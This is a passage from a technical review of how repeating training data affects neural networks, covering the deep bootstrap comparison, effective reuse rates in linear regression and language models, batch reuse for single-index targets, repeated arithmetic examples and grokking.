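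### Saturation, memorization and the test gap

The deep bootstrap comparison stops when training error falls below 1%. This suggests that the runs diverge because the offline network has fitted its data, but saturation, memorization and the opening of a gap in test performance are separate events that respond differently to more data.

The term "test gap" can mean either the generalization gap or the bootstrap gap. In the image experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the generalization gap opened well before the bootstrap gap. In the diffusion experiments, both gaps probably opened at about the same time, because the offline test loss began to rise and there is no reason for an online run to get worse.

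Bonnaire and colleagues found that the first copies consistently appeared some time after training and test loss separated, since the model has to overfit considerably before it can reproduce a whole image. Favero and colleagues marked the start of memorization by when the losses separated, so their "memorization time" is closer to when the gap opens.

The next table shows the effect of doubling $n$ in three settings. The U-Net is the middle-width one, and the starting value for when its losses separate is invented, because only the proportionality is known. The classifier figures use the formula that Attri and Guth fitted to CIFAR-10. The kernel is the simulated one with 400 input coordinates, and its time constants give only approximate times.

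| Setting and change in $n$ | Event | Before doubling | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion U-Net, 4,000 to 8,000 images | Image quality levels off | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Same | Training and test loss separate | 600,000 steps (assumed) | 1.2 million steps |
| Same | Copying begins | 1.2 million steps | 2.4 million steps |
| Image classifier, 4,000 to 8,000 images | Training accuracy reaches 95% | 116,000 samples processed | 157,000 samples processed |
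| Kernel regression, 8,000 to 16,000 samples | Training error approaches zero | time 88,000 | time 176,000 |
| Same | Offline and online test errors separate | time 1 million | time 1 million |

The kernel shows most clearly that saturation and the split between the runs are different events. Doubling the data from 8,000 to 16,000 samples doubles the time needed to fit the labels, but the runs still part when the online run learns the quadratic component of the target. Both sample sizes are too small for the offline run to learn that component, so the extra data don't change when the runs part or the final test error.

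The runs can therefore separate in two ways. In the kernel, the offline run stalls because it has nothing left to learn from its samples, and the gap opens when the online run next improves. In the diffusion models and the two-layer network, the offline run's predictions on new data get worse as it fits the peculiarities of its samples, so the gap can open even if the online run has stopped improving.

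The 1% rule works best when the runs part because training stalls, as in classifiers with clean labels. It can still end the comparison too soon, as it would in the kernel example, where the runs agree long after saturation. When fitting individual samples does harm, the rule can end the comparison too late, because the harm may begin while training error is still well above 1%. The rule can't be applied to diffusion models, which have no classification error. A rise in held-out loss would be a better warning for them, but it would mislead for classifiers, because their soft-error need not rise when their loss does.

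## How much new data is a repeated pass worth?

Someone who has run out of data needs more than a yes or no on whether old samples act like new ones. They need to know how many new samples would do as much good as another pass over the old ones. Yan et al. define this as the effective reuse rate. Train for $K$ passes over $N$ samples, then find the smallest dataset on which a single pass reaches the same test loss. The effective reuse rate is the size of that dataset divided by $N$:

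$$E(K, N) = \frac{1}{N}\min\{N' : L(1, N') \le L(K, N)\}$$

If ten passes over 1 million samples do as well as one pass over 6 million, $E$ is 6. If repeated samples were as good as new ones, $E$ would equal the number of passes, $K$, which is 10 here.

### The rate in linear regression

Yan et al. calculated $E$ for linear regression with noisy labels, using one sample per step and a constant learning rate. There are $d$ features and many more samples than features. Write $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ for the variances of the features, from largest to smallest, $\text{tr}(H)$ for their sum, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the label noise. With the best learning rate for each run, the population loss exceeds its lowest possible value by about

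$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H)}{8\lambda_d}\cdot\frac{\ln(KN)}{KN} \;\text{ when } K \ll \ln N, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{2N} \;\text{ when } K \gg \ln N$$

With few passes, the excess loss depends only on the product $KN$, so $K$ passes over $N$ samples do as well as one pass over $KN$ samples, and $E$ is close to $K$. With many passes, $K$ drops out. The model has reached the best fit to its $N$ noisy labels, and further passes can't average out noise that is the same every time. Setting this excess loss equal to that of a single pass gives the ceiling:

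$$E \approx \frac{\text{tr}(H)/d}{4\lambda_d}\,\ln N$$

The fraction is the average feature variance divided by four times the smallest. Suppose there are 100 features with an average variance of 1 and a smallest variance of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1.

| Training | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| 1 pass over 1 million samples | 0.00173 |
| 3 passes over 1 million samples | 0.00062 |
| 1 pass over 3 million samples | 0.00062 |
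| Very many passes over 1 million samples | 0.00005 |

The ceiling is about 35 here, so a million repeated samples are never worth more than about 35 million fresh ones. For 10,000 samples, the ceiling is about 23. These are approximations for large $N$, but they show why Yan et al. conclude that larger datasets can be repeated more.

The growth with $\ln N$ comes from the constant learning rate. In a single pass, the rate has to be high enough to learn the weakest feature and low enough to average out the noise, and this compromise makes the pass less efficient by a factor of $\ln N$. Lowering the rate during training avoids most of that inefficiency. Yan et al. show that the ceiling is then at most of order $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$, however large the dataset. Estimating a mean with a step size of $1/k$, where repetition gained nothing, is the extreme case, because there is only one feature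 and the ratio is 1.

They also solved a case without label noise, in which some features are much rarer than others. Each sample contains one feature. Feature $i$ appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-(a-b)}$ and has squared size $i^{-b}$, so the model learns it at a speed proportional to $i^{-a}$. After $KN$ steps, the model has learned roughly the first $(KN)^{1/a}$ features. But a dataset of $N$ samples contains only about the first $N^{1/(a-b)}$, and the model can't learn the rest however many passes it makes. It reaches this limit when $K$ is about $N^{b/(a-b)}$, and the ceiling on $E$ grows at the same rate. With $a = 4.5$ and $b = 1$, the exponent is $2/7$, or 0.286, and simulations gave 0.279. A thousand times as much data would then raise the ceiling about sevenfold.

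Yan et al. also changed the frequencies and sizes while keeping every learning speed the same, and the ceiling grew only as a power of $\ln N$. So the learning speeds alone don't determine how often data can usefully be repeated. More passes help when a feature is slow to learn because it is weak, but a feature that is slow to learn because it is rare may not be in the dataset at all.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, found that in some linear regression problems, test error falls faster as the number of samples grows if training makes several passes over them instead of one.

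### Why the reuse rate and the bootstrap gap can disagree

In their theory, Yan et al. choose the best learning rate separately for each run, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues held the whole procedure fixed and changed only the data. In the example above, the best rate for three passes is about a third of the best rate for one. If the three-pass run kept the one-pass rate, gradient noise would hold its excess loss near 0.0017, no better than after a single pass. An online run at that rate would stay at the same level, so the bootstrap gap would be almost zero even though neither repeated nor fresh samples were reducing the loss further.

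When $E$ is close to $K$, the two runs have the same length and nearly the same best learning rate, so the two measures agree. When $E$ is well below $K$, the bootstrap gap still compares runs of equal length, but $E$ compares a long offline run with a shorter online one that has its own learning rate.

A small bootstrap gap can also correspond to a lot of data. If doubling the data lowers the online loss only from 3.00 to 2.98, an offline run that ends 0.02 behind the larger online run does only as well as an online run with half as much data.

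### The four-pass rule for language models

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. They fitted a formula in which every repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Written as a reuse rate, it is

$$E(K) = 1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\right), \qquad R^* \approx 15$$

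By this formula, 4 passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh data, 16 are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. In one comparison at equal compute, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a test loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The common rule that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh data comes from this work. Muennighoff and colleagues remark that the near-full value of early repetitions is consistent with the deep bootstrap.

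The formula has two weaknesses. The rate depends only on $K$, so the formula allows the same number of passes on a small dataset as on a large one. And since $E$ can only rise with $K$, the formula can't describe a run whose test loss increases. It considerably underestimated the final loss of such runs, including some with 44 passes.

Yan et al. tested whether dataset size matters by training a model with about 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on each of five datasets, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They compared these runs with one on 200 billion fresh tokens. The reuse rate stayed close to $K$ for about five passes. With a billion tokens, it fell below three quarters of $K$ at about 5.2 passes, and this threshold rose with the logarithm of the dataset size. Every run used the same constant learning rate, unlike in their theory, so this is a deep bootstrap comparison measured in test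 loss. The rule of four passes holds up fairly well over this range, and the effect of dataset size is modest. They found the same trend, with a steeper rise, when they lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

### Larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same text

The number of useful passes also depends on the size of the model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over web text. They matched each offline run with an online run that had the same model size, number of tokens and learning-rate schedule, which is the closest large-scale counterpart to the original image experiments. The extra loss from repetition followed

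$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (K-1)\frac{M}{N}$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of distinct tokens, and loss is in bits per byte of text. A model with 100 million parameters that makes four passes over 500 million tokens has $z = 0.6$, and repetition costs it about 0.012 bits per byte. After 16 passes $z$ is 3 and the cost is about 0.066. Doubling the model while keeping the text the same doubles $z$, and slightly more than doubles the cost.

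They also found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes in runs that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At ten passes, an average value of one half means a reuse rate of 5.5. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, so those runs had a reuse rate below 1.

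In a separate experiment with a billion distinct tokens, the number of passes that gave the lowest test loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number on web text stayed near 4. This explains why studies that gave every model the same text found that repetition harms larger models more, while studies that gave larger models more text found no such trend.

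The order of the repetitions matters too. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary passes with runs that repeated each portion of the text several times in a row. The tokens and the number of repetitions were the same, but repeating consecutively raised test loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. A reuse rate measured over ordinary passes therefore doesn't apply to every way of repeating data.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, used a similar formula. In its simplest form,

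$$L_{\text{off}} = L_{\text{on}}(M, KN) + P\,(K-1)\frac{M}{N}$$

where $L_{\text{on}}$ is the predicted loss of an online run with the same model size and the same number of steps, and $P$ is a fitted constant. This is the deep bootstrap split applied to test loss, with the last term as the gap between the two runs. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and found that the gap grows somewhat faster than in proportion to the number of repetitions.

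They then used a more detailed version of the formula to choose a model size and number of passes for 250 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget. The result was 700 million parameters and five passes, while the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 500 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 22.9 against 23.9. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.) Lovelace and colleagues attribute the earlier formula's higher number of passes to a baseline fitted to another group's training runs. When they refitted the baseline to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, the two analyses agreed.

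### How the training method changes the rate

Most of these runs used little regularization, and stronger regularization makes repetition much less harmful. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising its strength from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant $P$ by about 70%. It also made single-pass training worse, so it helped only once a run had enough compute for repetition to matter. With 250 million tokens and a larger compute budget, the best configuration they chose using their formula under standard weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two passes, which reached a perplexity of 23.1. With strong weight decay, a model a third of that size trained for six passes reached 20.3.

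In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model can do with only 200 million training tokens but unlimited computing power. With standard settings, both extra passes and extra parameters eventually raised the test loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. Once they tuned weight decay as well, larger models did better throughout the range they tested. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual setting. They extrapolated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

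Ensembles that average the predictions of separately trained models worked better still. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat that limit of 3.43, and the estimated limit for a very large ensemble was 3.34. This estimate dropped to 3.27 when each model made more passes with less weight decay, although those settings made each model worse on its own. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that averaging reduces the harm from long training. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of large models and ensembles. That figure is not an effective reuse rate, because the standard method in this comparison also repeats its data.

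The value of a repeated pass also depends on the training objective. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens and predicts them from the rest, so its prediction task changes with each pass over a text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. Fitting the 2023 formula to these runs gave an $R^*$ of about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. They estimate that repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 passes in diffusion models, compared with four in autoregressive ones.

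A high reuse rate doesn't by itself make a good model. After one pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65 and the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive ones only with very long training. Their best loss was 3.55 after 500 passes, compared with 3.71 after 50 passes for the autoregressive models. In deep bootstrap terms, diffusion models learn slowly online but stay close to the online curve for much longer.

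Researchers disagree about the cause of diffusion's advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the variety of orders in which a diffusion model predicts tokens. Autoregressive models trained on 16 different orderings of each text came close to the diffusion result, while hiding some input tokens or randomly dropping attention connections didn't help. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly removing tokens, and reports that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay do as well or better. The comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues probably overstates diffusion's advantage over a well-tuned autoregressive model, because it used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this is far too low for so many passes.

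In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such techniques, including replacing tokens at random and predicting text from right to left, separately in autoregressive models. Some worked there too, while others failed or interfered with each other. These findings and the diffusion results both fit the explanation given for augmentation in image classifiers, that varying the data lets a network learn from it for longer.

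### Does text show the deep bootstrap pattern?

The early part of the pattern also appears in language models. For the first few passes, offline and online runs with the same number of steps have nearly the same test loss. Loss is a demanding test because it is the measure on which offline and online image classifiers differed most.

The original image classifiers stayed close in soft-error to their counterparts trained on fresh data for up to 100 passes, but autoregressive language models with standard settings fall noticeably behind in loss after roughly four to ten. Part of this difference may come from measuring soft-error in one case and loss in the other. The data may also contribute, because even an ideal model often can't predict the next word of a text, so ordinary text resembles a dataset with noisy labels.

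The original stopping rule also suits language models poorly, because a model would have to memorize nearly all of its text to get 99% of its training tokens right, and few training runs go that far. Test loss can start to rise long before then, as it did after about four passes in Chai and Xiong's model with 2 billion parameters. The claim that the two runs match until saturation therefore doesn't carry over to the test loss of language models. The evidence supports the view that the match weakens gradually from the first repetitions, at a rate that depends on the model's size, the amount of text and the regularization. For images, soft-error stayed level after the loss began to rise, but the evidence doesn't show whether it would do the same for text.

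## When does reusing data change the outcome from early on?

Language models trained on repeated text gradually fall behind models trained on fresh text. On some other problems, the offline and online runs differ after only a few steps or passes, and sometimes the offline run does better. Most of these problems are artificial and simple enough to show why the two runs differ.

### Two small regressions

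Nakkiran and colleagues constructed two toy regressions, one where online and offline test error match and one where they don't. In both, a linear model predicts a label from 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs, and the offline run uses its whole training set at every step. Ten of the inputs have variance 1, and the other 990 have variance 0.1. Only $x_1$, one of the ten with variance 1, affects the label. In the first problem, the label is $x_1$ itself and the offline run has 20 samples. The online run does far better. In the second, the label is the sign of $x_1$ and the offline run has 100 samples. The two runs stay fairly close, even as the offline run's training error drops well below its test error.

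A rough calculation explains the difference. The 990 weak inputs each have a variance of only 0.1, but their total variance is 99, and the offline run can use them to fit each label separately, much as kernel regression memorizes labels with its high-degree part. This acts on the strong inputs like a ridge penalty of strength 99. With $n$ samples, the offline run ends up with about $n/(n+99)$ of the correct weight on $x_1$, which is 17% for 20 samples and 50% for 100. It fits the rest of each training label with the weak inputs, which doesn't help on new samples.

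The online run learns the full correct weight. Its squared error falls to zero in the first problem but only to $1 - 2/\pi$, about 0.36, in the second, because a linear function cannot reproduce a sign. The two problems differ in both target and sample size, so the table adds the two missing combinations. The offline figures are estimates for a run that has completely fitted its training set.

| Label | Samples | Offline test error | Online test error |
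|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 20 | 0.73 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 100 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Sign of $x_1$ | 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Sign of $x_1$ | 100 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With the linear target, using five times as many samples cuts the gap from 0.73 to 0.27. Also changing the target reduces it only slightly further, to 0.22. By this estimate, the match holds better in the second problem mainly because it has more samples.

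In the first problem, the online and offline errors differ widely even if training stops at saturation. With the step size of 0.1 that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the offline run should fit its 20 samples within three or four steps. By then the online error is about 0.2 and the offline error is about 0.7.

### When test error rises during training

The match can also fail in epoch-wise double descent, where the offline run's test error temporarily rises during training. The rise is most common when some labels are wrong, and it can start while the network is still fitting them, before training error reaches its minimum. The online run doesn't get worse at that point, so a gap opens in the middle of training. The gap may partly close later, so someone who compares the runs only at the end can miss it.

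In the worst case, a single extra pass is enough to ruin a good solution. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied losses that are convex and have bounded slope, with parameters confined to a bounded region. One pass over $n$ samples with a step size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ brings the population loss to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its minimum, which is the best possible guarantee in this setting. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess loss after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ is of order

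$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt{T}$$

up to a maximum set by the size of the region. Take 10,000 samples and a step size of 0.01, and ignore constant factors. After one pass the excess loss is about 0.01. After two passes the formula gives 1.4, which is as bad as not training at all. An online run of 20,000 steps would still have an excess loss of order 0.01.

Smaller step sizes reduce the excess loss, but only slowly. The best step size for $T$ steps is $\eta = T^{-3/4}$, which gives an excess loss of order $T^{-1/4}$. It then takes $n^2$ steps, or $n$ passes, to match the loss that a single pass reaches with larger step sizes.

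The proof constructs a problem with a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, in which each sample penalizes a random subset of them. With so many directions, there is probably at least one that no training sample happens to penalize, although new samples will. Another term in the loss steers the parameters towards that direction. This can't happen during the first pass, because the parameters don't yet depend on the later samples. By the second pass, they can carry information about the whole training set.

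The theorem shows that a second pass can do harm even when the loss is convex and has bounded slope, but not that it usually does. Its example has more than 500 parameters per sample and a loss with sharp corners. For smooth convex losses at the same settings, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues limits the generalization gap after two passes to about 0.04, if gradients are no larger than 1. So if offline and online image classifiers match, the match must come from properties of the images and networks that this worst case lacks.

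### Targets that fresh data reveal slowly

Reusing data can also help with problems on which an online run makes almost no progress at first. The best understood are single-index targets, where the input $x$ is a Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates and the label depends on a single direction $w^*$:

$$y = g(w^* \cdot x)$$

The network has to find $w^*$. How hard this is for an online run depends on the information exponent of $g$, the smallest $k \geq 1$ for which

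$$\mathbb{E}[g(z)\,\text{He}_k(z)] \neq 0, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\text{He}_k$ is the $k$th Hermite polynomial. The first three are $z$, $z^2 - 1$ and $z^3 - 3z$, and they are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. If the exponent is 1, the label is correlated with the input along $w^*$. If $g$ is $\text{He}_3$, the exponent is 3, and no linear or quadratic function of the inputs is correlated with the label.

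A random starting vector has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with $w^*$. The average gradient pushes it towards $w^*$ with a strength proportional to the overlap raised to the power $k-1$, which is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ at the start. Averaging over $N$ samples leaves noise of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the push becomes noticeable only after about $d^{k-1}$ samples. For $k$ above 2, this agrees with the proven number of steps for online training with one sample per step. The proven number is of order $d$ for $k = 1$ and $d \log d$ for $k = 2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 3$, online training needs on the order of a million samples.

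Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that using the same batch twice can remove this barrier. They call the mechanism "hidden progress". The first step on a sample moves the weights $w$ along $x$ by an amount proportional to $y$. This hardly changes predictions on new inputs, but it changes $w \cdot x$ for that same sample by $cy$, where $c$ is not small because $x$ is a long vector. When the sample returns, its gradient contains the factor $y\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Keeping only the $cy$ part of $w \cdot x$ gives

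$$y\,\sigma'(cy) = \sigma'(0)\,y + c\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2 + \tfrac{c^2}{2}\sigma'''(0)\,y^3 + \dots$$

The gradient now includes powers of the label, and these can be correlated with $w^* \cdot x$ even when the label itself is not. For $y = z^3 - 3z$, the average of $yz$ is 0 but the average of $y^3 z$ is 324. The second step can therefore move the weights towards $w^*$.

In one simulation, Dandi and colleagues used this target with 5,000 input coordinates. An offline run that reused the same 15,000 samples at every step had a clear overlap with $w^*$ after two steps. An online run that drew 15,000 new samples at each step learned nothing. Both runs had the same batch size and number of steps, yet the offline run clearly outperformed the online run instead of matching it.

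The advantage of reusing data depends on the target. Both runs found the direction within a few steps when the exponent was 1. Neither did with the even function $\text{He}_4$, because every power of an even label is also even and therefore uncorrelated with $z$.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) extended the result from finding the direction to learning the whole function. It proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches can learn any polynomial $g$ from about $d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples needed depends on the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. For polynomials, the generative exponent is at most 2. In the paper's simulations with $\text{He}_3$, repeated training on a number of samples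 roughly proportional to $d$ reached a low test error, while online training had not even found the direction after on the order of $d^2$ samples.

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, showed that taking two gradient steps in a row on each sample before discarding it is enough to learn, in about $d \log d$ steps, almost all targets that depend on a few directions. One exception is sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few unknown inputs, each equal to 1 or −1.

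These gains don't necessarily require repeated data. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, point out that a single pass with a modified loss function achieves the same improvement as using each sample twice. To look for an advantage that this mechanism can't explain, they studied even targets. For $g(z) = z^2$ and a loss based on correlation, using the full dataset at every step gave no advantage. When they capped the function at large values, full-batch training needed only about $d$ samples, while a single pass needs about $d \log d$. The improvement is only a logarithmic factor, about 7 for $d = 1{,}000$.

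Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that reusing a batch overcomes the information exponent only if the learning rate for the first of the two steps is large enough. With a small first step, $c$ is small, so the higher powers of the label have little effect and training needs as many samples as online training does. They also designed an online method that updates the two layers in turn with different learning rates and overcomes the information exponent for some targets without reusing data.

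It is unclear whether reuse also helps with very small steps over many passes. Dandi and colleagues expect it to, because the changes in $w \cdot x$ can build up. But Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best known bounds for full-batch training with infinitely small steps still depend on the information exponent.

### Arithmetic learned from repeated examples

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found a similar advantage in transformers trained on arithmetic. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, and they scored each model by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it predicted correctly. After about a billion training examples, models that had repeated 25 million distinct examples 42 times scored 62 on average, while models trained on fresh examples scored 27. Repetition already helped after 30 million examples,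 when models that repeated 1 or 5 million examples scored 20, compared with 13 for the rest. But the models with 1 million examples soon began to overfit and never scored above 21.

The difference was larger for multiplication modulo 67, where the model must give the remainder after dividing a product by 67. All the models in the table trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats.

| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Models with 99% accuracy |
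|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

A model that always answers zero gets 3% accuracy. No model had learned the task even after 2 billion fresh examples, whereas 5 of 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples had. The evidence from a third task, computing the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, is weaker. Four of 30 models trained on repeated data learned it, compared with none of five trained on fresh data, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

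Repeating a small part of the data was enough to improve the results. In one experiment on common divisors, a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed random set of 50,000 and the rest were new. The average score rose from 25 to 67. Choosing the repeated examples carefully helped little or not at all, but each batch had to mix repeated and new examples. Models failed to learn when each batch contained only one kind.

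Charton and Kempe left open why this works. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based mainly on sparse parity with 20 input bits, six of which determine the label. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible inputs. Full-batch training on a random 16,384 of them succeeded in 1,500 steps, while training on all of them at every step took more than 2,000. Training on every possible input follows the exact gradient of the population loss, so noisy gradients can't explain why it was slower. Hidden progress doesn't explain the difference either, because transforming the label doesn't make a parity easier to learn.

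Their explanation is that the second-layer weights grow sooner on a small dataset, which speeds up the first layer. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but its gradient is proportional to the second-layer weights, which start out small. In a simplified model they analyse, the initial gradient on a second-layer weight is of order $1/d$ over the whole population. In a random sample of $N$ inputs, chance correlations raise it to order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is larger when $N$ is below $d^2$.

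Two experiments support this account. Starting with a small, randomly labeled dataset sped up training about as much as starting with a correctly labeled one, so the early benefit doesn't come from learning the task. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the initial size of each layer, the small dataset's advantage disappeared on parity. In transformers, adjusting the attention weights narrowed the difference but didn't always remove it. Much of the benefit of repetition in these experiments therefore comes from correcting settings that are poorly suited to the task, and better settings would have helped the online run too.

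Larger models show signs of the same effect. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on worked-out reasoning improve more from extra passes over a small set than from the same number of updates on a larger one. Training on solutions with wrong final answers often worked as well as training on correct ones. That resembles the result with random labels, although a solution with a wrong answer can still contain a lot of sound reasoning. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues link the benefit of repetition to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select relevant parts of its input. In their account, a model takes longer to learn to attend to the few relevant items when its data are more varied, and repetition can speed this up.

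### Grokking and progress after saturation

Reuse can also delay learning until long after the offline run has fitted its data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple rules. In some cases, accuracy on held-out examples stayed at chance well after the network had fitted its training set, then rose to 100%. They called this "grokking", and it took more training with smaller datasets.

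The deep bootstrap comparison stops at saturation, when a network that will later grok may still have chance-level test error. If so, its final error will be much lower than its error at saturation, and one of the two approximations that connect an offline run's final error with the online curve fails. The other approximation may also fail, depending on how much an online run would have learned by the same step.

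That comparison is hard to make on such small tasks. Arithmetic modulo 97, for instance, has only 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, so 74 batches of 128 would use them all. The closest thing to an online run is training on all the pairs. Networks generalize after less training when the dataset is larger, so such a run would probably learn sooner than the offline one, but this is an extrapolation.

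Charton and Kempe's multiplication task has about a trillion possible pairs, enough to compare repeated data with fresh data. The online runs, which used fresh data, failed, while many of the runs that repeated 25 or 50 million examples made substantial progress without a grokking-like delay. Runs with 10 million examples or fewer overfitted and had not learned the task by the end of training. For arithmetic, reuse can help or hurt depending on the number of distinct examples.

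*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training set in ways that don't generalize. Training finds one of these solutions quickly, then moves slowly towards smaller weights that also work on new data. The paper also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and required an unusual setup.

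Grokking doesn't require a neural network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and other simple models, and shows that adding irrelevant inputs can induce it on algorithmic datasets. Like the 990 weak inputs in the toy regression, these probably let the model fit the labels without learning the rule. In the toy regression, training stops changing the model once it fits the labels, so the test error stays high. Grokking needs something that keeps changing the model after that point, such as a penalty on large weights.

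### What is different about image classification

Runs on reused and fresh data differ in the linear toy regression, the arithmetic tasks and sparse parity, even though all three have exact labels. So label noise isn't the main difference between these cases and image classification. It does make double descent worse, and it caused the two runs to differ in Fonseca and Guidetti's experiments on handwritten characters.

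Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps between training on reused data and training on fresh data when training sets were small and when the data was not augmented. Their main image experiments used 50,000 images with augmentation, while their toy linear regression had only 20 samples and 990 input features that the model could use to memorize them.

The tasks where reuse helps probably differ from image classification mainly in how hard the first step is. Image classifiers start to improve almost immediately on fresh data, because even simple features such as colour are correlated with the label. They resemble the single-index targets with an exponent of 1, which both of Dandi and colleagues' runs learned quickly. On $\text{He}_3$, parity and modular multiplication, fresh data provide almost no useful signal at first, so anything that gets the offline run past this stage sooner can put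 it ahead.

Liu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The advantage of small datasets grew with the difficulty of the task and the depth of the network, and it shrank as networks became wider and behaved more like kernel methods. The researchers expect no advantage in linear regression and don't expect to see it directly in much ordinary text. None of these studies varied the difficulty of the first step within image classification, so the explanation is untested there. It also doesn't obviously account for the satellite images in Barseghyan and colleagues' study, where repeated images worked better than fresh ones even though the network also learned well from fresh ones.

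## Do the two runs pass through the same stages in the same order?

The deep bootstrap finding suggests that an offline run should enter the same stages as an online run, at about the same steps, until it has fitted its data. If so, a smaller dataset would end the sequence earlier without changing the order of the stages.

Suppose an online run enters three stages at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000. An offline run that saturates at step 5,000 because its dataset is small would reach only the first stage. With a larger dataset, the run might saturate at step 20,000 and reach the first two. Kernel regression behaves much like this. The offline run learns the low-degree parts of the target in order and then stops.

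The prediction would fail if an offline run swapped two stages or skipped one that should have started well before saturation. It would also fail if the run entered new stages after saturation, as in grokking, or entered a stage that the online run never enters, such as memorizing its training set.

### Why matching test error is weak evidence

Networks with equal test error can compute different functions, and average test error is an especially poor measure of rare skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a dataset of 500 sparse parity subtasks, each with three relevant bits, whose frequencies follow a power law. The networks learned each subtask abruptly but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. The 100th most common subtask makes up about 0.05% of the samples, so guessing on it instead of mastering it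 raises a network's average error by only about 0.03 percentage points. With a bootstrap gap of 1 percentage point, one network could have failed to learn more than thirty such subtasks that the other had mastered.

If a stage cuts test error by 10 points and the offline run enters it much later than the online run, the two error curves will visibly separate. The curves stay close in the image experiments, so the two runs are unlikely to reach their largest improvements at very different times.

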